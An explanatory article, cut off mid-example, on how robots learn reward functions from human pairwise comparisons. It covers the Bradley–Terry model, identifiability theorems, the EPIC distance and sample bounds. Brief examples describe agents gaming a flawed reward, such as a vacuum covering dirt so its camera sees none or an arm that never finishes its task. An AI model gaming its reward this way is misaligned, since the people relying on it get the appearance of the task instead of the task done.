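# Learning robot rewards from human pairwise preferences: how many comparisons it takes and what they determine

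## How a robot learns a reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning gives a robot a goal without requiring anyone to write it as a formula. A person watches two of the robot's behaviours, usually as short videos, and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a number, and the robot then trains to collect a high total. Engineers use the method for manipulation (arms and hands that move objects) and locomotion (walking, running, hopping). Developers use much the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to adjust large language models to what people prefer.

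Robotics researchers began working this way around 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag were interested in robot swarms, where an expert can tell good collective behaviour from bad but can neither demonstrate it nor write a reward for each robot. In their *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot showed a candidate behaviour, the expert ranked it against others, and a program used the rankings to estimate how good further candidates would be. They tested this on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng et al. (2011) instead learned to rank the actions open to a robot in a given situation, and Fürnkranz et al. (2012) developed this into a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The same year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had the program choose which behaviour to show next, and a couple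 of dozen rankings were enough for a competent result on two small simulated problems. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, while Sadigh and colleagues worked on choosing the most informative pair to show.

### Why engineers avoid writing the reward by hand

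A reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would compute how well an egg is scrambled from camera pixels and joint angles. Even when a task has an obvious end state, how the robot reaches it also matters. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of setting a table, where the layout of the cutlery matters, but so do the care taken with fragile plates, the speed, and whether the arm swings a knife towards somebody.

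*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty of designing a reward by hand to four problems. First, a robot may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward has to guide the robot on the way to the goal, and rewards for progress are hard to balance against the reward for reaching it. Third, the designer may want to rule out some events entirely, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite one. Fourth, when aims such as speed and care compete, the designer has to decide how much weight each gets, often by trying several weightings and looking at what the robot does.

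Software can instead infer a reward from demonstrations of the task done well, but good demonstrations are hard to get. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people demonstrate poorly, partly because steering an arm with many joints by remote control is difficult. Specialising a modern general-purpose robot model to a new task typically takes hundreds of demonstrations, according to Bıyık in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. If a robot's body is very unlike a human's, there may be no one who can demonstrate the task at all, but almost anyone can recognise which of two attempts went better.

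### The loop

A robot arm reaching for a mug on a desk receives an observation at every time step (joint angles, perhaps a camera image) and carries out an action (a command to the motors). Its policy is the rule that picks the action from the observation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, often a second or two. A reward function scores each step. It might add a little for each step that brings the gripper closer to the mug and subtract something for hitting a lamp. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards.

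The true reward is the one that expresses what the person wants, and the software has no access to it. It works with a substitute, the learned reward or reward model, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in an observation and an action and puts out a number. Training then goes round in a circle:

1. The current policy runs and the program stores the trajectories. At the start the policy is untrained, so the first clips show more or less random movement.
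2. The program cuts out segments and chooses which two to show, either at random or by some estimate of which pair would be most informative.
3. A person watches both and picks one. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues the person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, trains the robot with the reward model supplying the reward at each step.
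6. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and new pairs to ask about.

Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people are too slow to score all of it, so a reward model is trained to do most of the scoring. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the robot's interactions and used the model to score the rest.

### Online and offline

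In the online version, the person answers questions during training. In the human tests in *RIME* (2024), the training program halts, saves pairs of segments as small animations, waits while the person compares them, then updates the reward model and resumes. The timing matters because the robot's behaviour keeps changing. A reward model fitted only to early, unskilled behaviour has no data on what a competent policy does, so its reward estimates for that policy are unreliable. Christiano and colleagues tested this by asking all the questions at the beginning. On the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

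The offline version starts from a fixed collection of trajectories and a fixed set of labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program first adds machine-made labels to the human ones. It then follows the standard steps of fitting the reward model, using it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and training a policy on those records without new trials. The set of human labels can be small. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) includes tests with 200 human-labelled pairs for Meta-World, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and 100 pairs for a simulated pen-handling task.

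With offline learning, no one has to wait by the robot. However, people can only compare behaviours already in the collection, which limits coverage, or how well those behaviours represent the situations the trained robot will later reach. Torne and colleagues combine the two approaches by working in rounds, running the latest policy on the robot, collecting preferences on the new trajectories and retraining. They avoid the algorithms common in simulation, which learn only from fresh trials, because these need too many trials on a physical robot.

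### Fitting the reward to the answers

The fit needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* is *i*'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as an exponential allows the scores to take any value, negative ones included. For robots the items are segments and the score of a segment is its return. With $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$ for the returns that the reward model gives to segments A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

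$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work similarly: the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

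where $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person in fact gave.

Suppose the model currently gives segment A a return of 3 and segment B a return of 2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. The slope of the loss is −0.27 for A's return and +0.27 for B's, where 0.27 is the probability the model gave to B. One gradient descent step of size one, applied directly to the returns, raises A to 3.27 and lowers B to 1.73. The predicted chance of A rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.19. An answer the model gave a lower probability changes the returns more. If the person had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the same step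 would have moved each return by 0.73, to 2.27 for A and 2.73 for B, which reverses their order.

In a real system, the program adjusts the network's weights, which also changes the rewards for every other segment that resembles these two. This is how a few hundred answers can produce rewards for millions of steps, but it can also spread an error to similar segments.

The formula uses only the gap between the returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them. The size of the gap reflects how consistent the answers are. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the best fit is a gap of about 1. If all of them choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, so practitioners add a penalty on large network weights. Raters also sometimes make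 mistakes even when the choice is clear, and Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71.

### What one answer leaves out

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of choosing between a trajectory in which a car speeds up at an intersection and one in which it slows down. The choice can carry a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the model already gives one answer a probability of 0.73, the limit is 0.84 bits, and some of that reflects noise in the rater's choice. Seven hundred answers therefore carry less than 90 bytes in total. A demonstration, by contrast, supplies an action for every step of the trajectory.

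The label also doesn't show which moment decided the rater's choice. A 25-step segment with a return of 3 might earn 0.12 at every step, or 3 at the instant of the grasp and nothing otherwise, and the formula treats the two alike. Fitting pushes the predicted reward up equally at every step of the preferred segment. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods built on Bradley–Terry do not address it. Shorter clips narrow down the moment, but a rater needs some time to understand even a short clip. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) use whole trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

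The label also doesn't record which feature of the behaviour decided the person's choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe an arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that scores redness rather than size fits these labels perfectly.

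A comparison also gives no information about the weight of a feature that doesn't vary within the pair. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance to a laptop and distance to a person. If both trajectories pass the laptop at the same distance, the laptop term cancels out of the difference in reward, whatever its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add that people can attend to only so much at once. Someone watching whether the coffee spills may not notice how close the mug came to a bystander, but under the standard formula, the answer still counts as evidence about both.

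Sometimes the person has no clear overall preference between two trajectories. In Torne and colleagues' task of moving toast to a plate, one trajectory might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. A forced choice between these gives little information about the person's preferences on hygiene or dropping.

### Three costs under one name

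In papers, a method described as "sample-efficient" or "feedback-efficient" may need fewer human answers, less human time or less robot time. A method can reduce one of these and increase another.

The same number of comparisons can take different amounts of human time, because some questions are harder to answer than others. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), non-expert users gave about 8.7 preferences a minute, or 14 ratings of single behaviours. On a simulated running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two videos looked so alike. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because their raters watched clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories and answered in three to five seconds on average. Torne and colleagues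 found that once a person has watched a pair, asking about speed, care and placement separately takes about half the time per label.

Counting minutes seems the fairer measure, which is why *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots performance against feedback time. But reported times can include more than the time spent answering. In the *RIME* sessions with a hopping robot, labelling took about 5 minutes of a total commitment of about 20. The sessions in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) lasted from around 22 minutes to around an hour, including time spent waiting for the policy to train.

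Robot time is plentiful in simulation but often the scarcest resource in a laboratory. A method that needs only a hundred labels but a million robot steps would look excellent on a simulated benchmark but be useless on a physical arm. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) concludes that on a real robot it may be worth asking people more often if that reduces the number of trials.

### Two questions

The number of comparisons needed to get a good result on a given test is a separate question from how many different rewards those comparisons leave possible. Much of the literature reasonably focuses mainly on the first question. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their aim was a competent policy and that an accurate estimate of its value was only a means to it. Their program nonetheless worked with the whole set of feature weightings consistent with the expert's rankings so far, which is relevant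 to the second question. Wirth and colleagues add that the learned reward need not equal the true one, so long as both lead to the same best behaviour.

The box example shows why that condition matters. Rewarding size and rewarding redness lead to the same behaviour as long as the large box is red, so the arm would pass a test with those boxes after very few labels. A thousand more comparisons of the same two boxes would not distinguish the two rewards. If a large blue box is placed next to a small red one, an arm that learned to reward redness will reach for the red box, which is too small for the toys.

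## What unlimited comparisons would determine in theory

Even if a person compared everything the robot could possibly do, as many times as anyone liked, more than one reward would still fit the answers. Often, though, the remaining rewards all lead to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how far several kinds of data can narrow down the reward.

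### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues put two reward functions in the same group if they would produce the same data. If the data were a complete ranking of trajectories, each group would contain all the reward functions that yield the same ranking. With unlimited data, a program can find the group that contains the true reward function, but the data can't distinguish it from the others in that group.

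This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group makes the same policy best. More formally, let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the policy that is best under $R$. The data are sufficient if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. In the box example, the rewards for size and for redness are in the same group, which is harmless until there is a large blue box, because the two rewards can then favor different policies.

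The theorems concern a world with a finite number of states, all of which the program can observe. Each step, or transition, consists of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and the reward gives each transition a number, $R(s,a,s')$. To compute the return $G$, the program multiplies the reward $t$ steps in by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to 1.

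### Potential shaping and masking

Most of the ambiguity comes from two ways of changing a reward. For potential shaping, choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, with zero for states in which the task is over. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot now earns something extra for moving to a state of higher potential and pays it back if it returns. Let the potential be minus the distance in centimetres between gripper and mug, and ignore discounting. Moving from 30 cm to 20 cm away earns 10 extra points, and moving back costs 10. Over a segment of $n$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

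$$G' = G + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the trajectory never ends, $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot cannot change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 and also showed that any other added term changes the best policy for some reward and some dynamics.

Shaping can still change how fast a robot learns, since a reward for every centimetre of progress guides it more than a reward only for completing the grasp. Christiano and colleagues found that, with enough labels, some simulated robots did slightly better when trained on the learned reward than on the true one. They suspected that the learned reward was better shaped.

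Masking lets the reward take any value on some set of transitions $\mathcal{X}$ but requires $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s')$ for every transition outside it. Two such sets matter here. Impossible transitions are those that physics rules out, such as the gripper passing through the desk. Unreachable transitions include these and any others the robot could never get to from its starting states, such as moving a cup in a locked room.

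### Comparisons with noise

Suppose that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. By Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons of all possible segments, of every length, then determine the reward of every possible transition. Only impossible transitions remain free. The proof takes a few lines. Segments of every length include one of length zero, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If people prefer a single step to this empty segment with probability $p$, the formula can be turned around to give the reward of the step:

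$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the better option, and the usual formula sets it to 1. With that value, a step that people prefer to no step 73% of the time has a reward of about 1, and one that they prefer 27% of the time has a reward of about −1.

People can't watch an empty clip or judge whether a twenty-fifth of a second of reaching is better than nothing. Comparing a five-step segment with its own first four steps would serve the same purpose, because their returns differ by the discounted reward of the fifth step. Either way, the proof needs segments of different lengths, whereas in practice the two clips are nearly always equally long. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

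If people compare only whole trajectories, each beginning in one of the robot's starting states, more remains undetermined. By Theorem 3.9, the answers fix the reward up to a mask of unreachable transitions and any potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential $k$. Such shaping lowers every return by $k$, so the differences between returns stay the same. No number of whole-trajectory comparisons can therefore solve the credit assignment problem of whether the points came during the reach or at the grasp. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot that stays in the same environment, because neither shaping nor unreachable transitions affect the best policy.

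### Comparisons without noise

In theory, noisy answers contain more information than error-free ones. Error-free answers reveal only the order of the returns, which is ordinal information. When answers are noisy, how often people choose each option also reveals the size of the gaps between returns, which is cardinal information.

Suppose an arm is carrying a glass. It can drop the glass, put it on the nearest counter, or put it on the high shelf where it belongs. In one version of the true reward, these outcomes are worth 0, 1.2 and 2; in another, they are worth 0, 1.2 and 10. The order is the same, so a person who never errs gives the same answers in both versions. Now suppose the arm reaches the shelf on only half its attempts and otherwise drops the glass. An attempt is worth 1 on average in the first version, so the arm should use the counter. In the second version, an attempt is worth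 5 on average, so the arm should try for the shelf.

Noisy answers would distinguish the two versions. People would choose the shelf over the counter 69% of the time in the first, where the gap is 0.8, and 99.98% of the time in the second, where it is 8.8. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that noiseless comparisons cannot always identify the best policy. Their proof uses a similar gamble, with a safe outcome worth 0, a loss of 10 and a win of either 9 or 11.

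Knox and colleagues also give a case that involves no chance, illustrated here with added numbers. A robot can end its task in a single step with a penalty of 10, or take a two-step route. The route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. A person who compares single steps without error gives identical answers in both cases, since 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Comparing two-step clips would distinguish these two cases, but the paper shows how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length.

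How much the order leaves open depends on the environment. Theorem 3.10 gives limits for noiseless comparisons of segments. At the least, the answers leave open the overall scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions. At the most, they leave open every reward that keeps the transitions in the same order and keeps zero at zero. Both extremes occur. In one environment, a robot has a single state and two actions, worth 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the better action once ties with taking the other one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between their rewards. In another, a robot earns a positive reward on its first step and nothing afterwards. Whatever the size of that reward, every segment that includes the first step beats every segment that doesn't, so the answers don't determine its size.

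| Unlimited comparisons | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, segments of every length | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy, whole trajectories | Unreachable transitions; shaping with equal potential at all starting states | Yes |
| Noiseless, segments of every length | Impossible transitions and scale; in some environments everything except order and zero | Not always |
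| Noiseless, whole trajectories | At least scale, unreachable transitions and the same shaping (Theorem 3.11); the full extent is unknown | Not always |

Researchers testing these methods in simulation often use a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from the true reward in place of a person. The one in Christiano and colleagues' experiments always picked the segment with the higher true reward, so its data were noiseless. Another remedy is to ask people to compare gambles, such as having the glass on the counter for certain or taking an even chance of its being on the shelf or the floor. By Theorem 3.12, error-free answers to all such questions determine the reward up to scale, shaping and unreachable transitions, which is enough to determine the best policy.

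### If the noise has a different form

The extra information in noisy answers depends on the formula that turns frequencies into gaps in return. Suppose that 94 out of 100 people prefer segment A. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the gap is 2.75. If one answer in ten is a coin toss, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the gap is 4.49. That one frequency is not enough to tell which assumption is right, and when a decision involves risk, a gap of the wrong size can change which policy looks best.

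Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines a more awkward possibility. People may choose between two options at nearly equal rates because the options are almost equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one option over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, $\beta$ is now the attention that this particular pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever option comes first. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default tendency, the fitted reward is simply a rescaled version of the true one.

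If attention varies, the fit can get the ranking wrong. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the best Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data of this kind puts B above A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the A–B and B–C results would imply that 92% of people prefer A to C. No set of scores reproduces all three frequencies, and the closest fit puts B first because so many people prefer it to C.

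Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of default tendencies reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. If default tendencies are ruled out but attention can still vary freely, every set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each pair fits. The noisy answers then determine only the order of the rewards, so 0, 1.2, 2 fits as well as 0, 1.2, 10.

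Researchers can at least detect the mismatch in the example, because under Bradley–Terry the log odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) must add up to zero. Xing checked this on human votes between chatbot answers and found more deviation than chance would explain. People watching robots may behave differently, but their attention probably varies across clips of a fast-moving machine.

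*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with options whose rewards vary randomly by different amounts. Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of each option's reward, but both become identifiable if people also judge each option against two fixed standards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids the formula by using comparisons only to estimate which of two policies is better, then moving the policy toward the better one.

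### A constant added to every step

As Knox and colleagues describe, restricting comparisons to clips of equal length makes it impossible to detect a constant $c$ added to the reward of every step. Without discounting, two 25-step clips would both gain $25c$, so the difference between their total rewards would not change, and neither would the predicted probability of any answer.

Whether adding a constant to the reward matters depends on how the task ends. If an arm's task ends when it puts the mug down and the true reward is −1 per step, finishing in 10 steps gives a return of −10 and taking 50 gives −50, so the arm should hurry. Adding 2 to the reward at every step makes those returns +10 and +50, so the best policy is never to put the mug down. The labels fit both rewards equally well. If every attempt lasts exactly 50 steps, the constant adds 100 to every return and does not change how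 the returns rank. In a task that never ends, adding a constant is a case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

Comparing complete attempts of different lengths would reveal the constant. In the example, adding 2 per step shifts the difference between the 10-step and 50-step attempts by 80. Knox and colleagues ran into the problem in their own experiments and propose instead to model people as judging how far each decision falls short of the best available one. Under that model, the constant affects people's answers.

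Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing episodes of variable length. In the standard versions of their simulated tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. They let the attempt continue and added a penalty to the true reward, which the robot had to learn about from the comparisons. They said they did this because an early ending reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is part of why fixed-length tasks became common practice.

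### From simulation to the physical robot

A reward learned in a simulator may later guide a robot on a real desk, where friction and motor response differ. Potential shaping does no harm there because it preserves the best policy under any dynamics. Skalse and colleagues identify another ambiguity that can change the best policy when the dynamics change.

Suppose nudging a cup in the simulator leaves it upright 80% of the time and tips it over 20% of the time. The true reward is +1 for upright and −4 for tipped, so a nudge is worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on average. A reward of −1 for upright and +4 for tipped also averages 0. Data that depend only on the average value of each action, such as demonstrations by an expert in the simulator, cannot distinguish these two rewards. On a real desk where the cup tips half the time, a nudge averages −1.5 under the true reward and +1.5 under the alternative.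 Theorem 4.2 extends this to every action whose dynamics have changed. For any choice of average values for these actions, some reward fits the original data perfectly and produces those values in the new environment.

Noisy comparisons avoid this problem, because the person sees what happened to the cup and can compare a clip in which it tips with one in which it doesn't. But many simulators are deterministic. If the simulated cup never tips, tipping is an impossible transition there, and by Theorem 3.8 its reward can take any value. The reward model will still assign a reward to a tipped cup on the real desk, but that reward will come from how the network happens to generalise.

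Theorem 4.2 also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, a nudge from a given state earns the same reward however the cup lands, so there is no reward to shift between outcomes. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues have this form. This restriction removes the ambiguity, but it is justified only if the true reward has the same form, and it doesn't help with states that the robot never reached in the simulator.

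### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Because rewards that look different can be equivalent, comparing them number by number is misleading. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

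$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ an action, all drawn at random. Shaping changes the reward of a step and the average rewards around it by amounts that cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

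EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that wouldn't show up if you trained a policy and watched it in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If the robot always moves where it intends to, both rewards make the same route best, so a test without slipping would show no difference. On a slippery floor, one of them favours a detour away from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

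Another test used a simulated point that has to steer round a wall to a goal. The reward learned from computer-generated comparisons had a distance of about 0.07 from the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward scored −5.57, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward, and it also did well after the wall moved.

The EPIC distance $D$ bounds the return lost by training on $R_B$ instead of the true reward $R_A$, but only loosely. This lost return is at most $16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ reflects how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies visit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D$ is already 1,600, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is tiny.

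Coverage matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on the transitions of a randomly moving agent and almost zero on those of an expert, but a policy trained on Mirage scored about −30. The distance rose to 0.40 when measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot.

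*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a further objection. EPIC's standard form pairs up states at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions outside the training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. Some of these transitions are jumps that no robot could make, and comparisons don't determine the reward on such jumps. This problem disappears when the reward depends only on the state reached. The distance then reduces to a plain correlation between the two rewards, a shortcut that *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses for a reward computed from images.

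EPIC also treats rewards that differ by a constant as identical, so it would miss the case of the arm that never puts the mug down. It needs the true reward or a good stand-in, which is seldom available outside a simulator.

### What the theorems assume, and what a robot with a camera has

The results on noisy comparisons rest on four main assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the program observes them fully.
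- The number of answers is unlimited, so the program knows the exact frequency of each choice.
- People compare every pair of possible segments or trajectories.
- The noise follows the assumed formula.

They also assume that a single number sums up what the person wants. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with several competing objectives, adding a constant is no longer the only change to the returns that leaves the answers the same.

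A robot that sees through a camera does not fully meet any of the four requirements. No one can collect unlimited answers, and a few hundred labels give at most a rough estimate of any frequency. Xing notes that if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, raters need not compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects any two items. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people only compare items within separate categories, the scores in one category have no fixed relation to those in another. If a robot's raters compare grasps only with grasps and walks only with walks, their answers give it no basis for trading one off against the other.

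As for the noise, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences will ever be entirely correct. Their argument is about demonstrations, but it applies equally to comparisons.

The assumption about states is the hardest to meet when observations come from cameras. An image doesn't show how heavy a mug is or what is behind it, so two situations that deserve different rewards can look the same. Christiano and colleagues mention that a reward model could compensate by taking in the whole sequence of observations. The rater's view is also incomplete. The standard simulated tasks penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a rater cannot see torque in a video.

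Even if images did show everything relevant, there are far too many to compare them all. The theorems treat every state separately and require each one to appear in some comparison. A camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so the network has to infer the reward of nearly every new image from its resemblance to earlier ones. If all the large boxes in the comparisons were red, every image of a large blue box is effectively masked, because Theorem 3.8 would determine the reward for such an image only if somebody had compared a clip containing it.

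## How many comparisons theory requires

When the number of labels is limited, theorems can only bound how far the learned reward is likely to be from the true one. Most assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the arm's speed or its distance from a laptop, so the program only has to learn the $d$ weights.

### The maximum-likelihood bound

The standard way of fitting a reward, which minimises the cross-entropy loss, is also called maximum likelihood, because it finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound its error. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the fitted ones, and $x_i$ the difference in features between the two items in comparison $i$. The true gap in reward is $w \cdot x_i$ and the learned gap is $\hat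 w \cdot x_i$, so the average squared error over the $n$ comparisons is

$$E^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w)\cdot x_i\big)^2$$

If people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert^2 \;\le\; C\left(\frac{\kappa^2\,\big(d + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n} + \lambda B^2\right)$$

- $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.
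- $B$ is the largest length that the weight vector can have, which has to be assumed beforehand.
- $\lambda$ is any positive number. It can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights could vary.
- $\kappa = 2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the largest possible gap in reward between two items.
- $C$ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

The number of labels needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many labels.

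However, $E$ only measures error on the pairs that people compared. A feature that never varies within a pair, like the laptop distance in the earlier example, is zero in every $x_i$, so its weight can be completely wrong without affecting $E$. The $\lambda$ terms only limit the error in that weight to some multiple of $B$, however large $n$ is. If one pair in a hundred differs in a feature, only about 100 of 10,000 comparisons give information about its weight.

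The factor $\kappa$ appears because a predictable answer reveals little about the size of the gap. For whole trajectories, $M$ grows with length. If two clips can differ by at most 0.2 in reward at each step, $\kappa$ is about 150 for 25-step clips and about 22,000 for 50-step clips. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) improves the bound by replacing $\kappa^2$ with $\kappa$, but going from 25 to 50 steps would still multiply this factor by almost 150. This is a worst case because it treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as possible.

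### Four options and one crucial label

A small $E$ doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four options and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9. For a robot, the first feature could be knocking over a lamp and the second could be moving smoothly. The third feature is zero for every option, so its weight has no effect.

| Option | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky answer |
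|---|---|---|---|
| 1: knocks over the lamp, smooth | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2: knocks over the lamp, jerky | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3: spares the lamp, jerky | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4: spares the lamp, smooth | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Option 4 is best. But of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in smoothness. Only the remaining comparison, between options 2 and 3, gives evidence about the lamp. The true reward gap between those two options is 1, so the rater picks the wrong one with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%.

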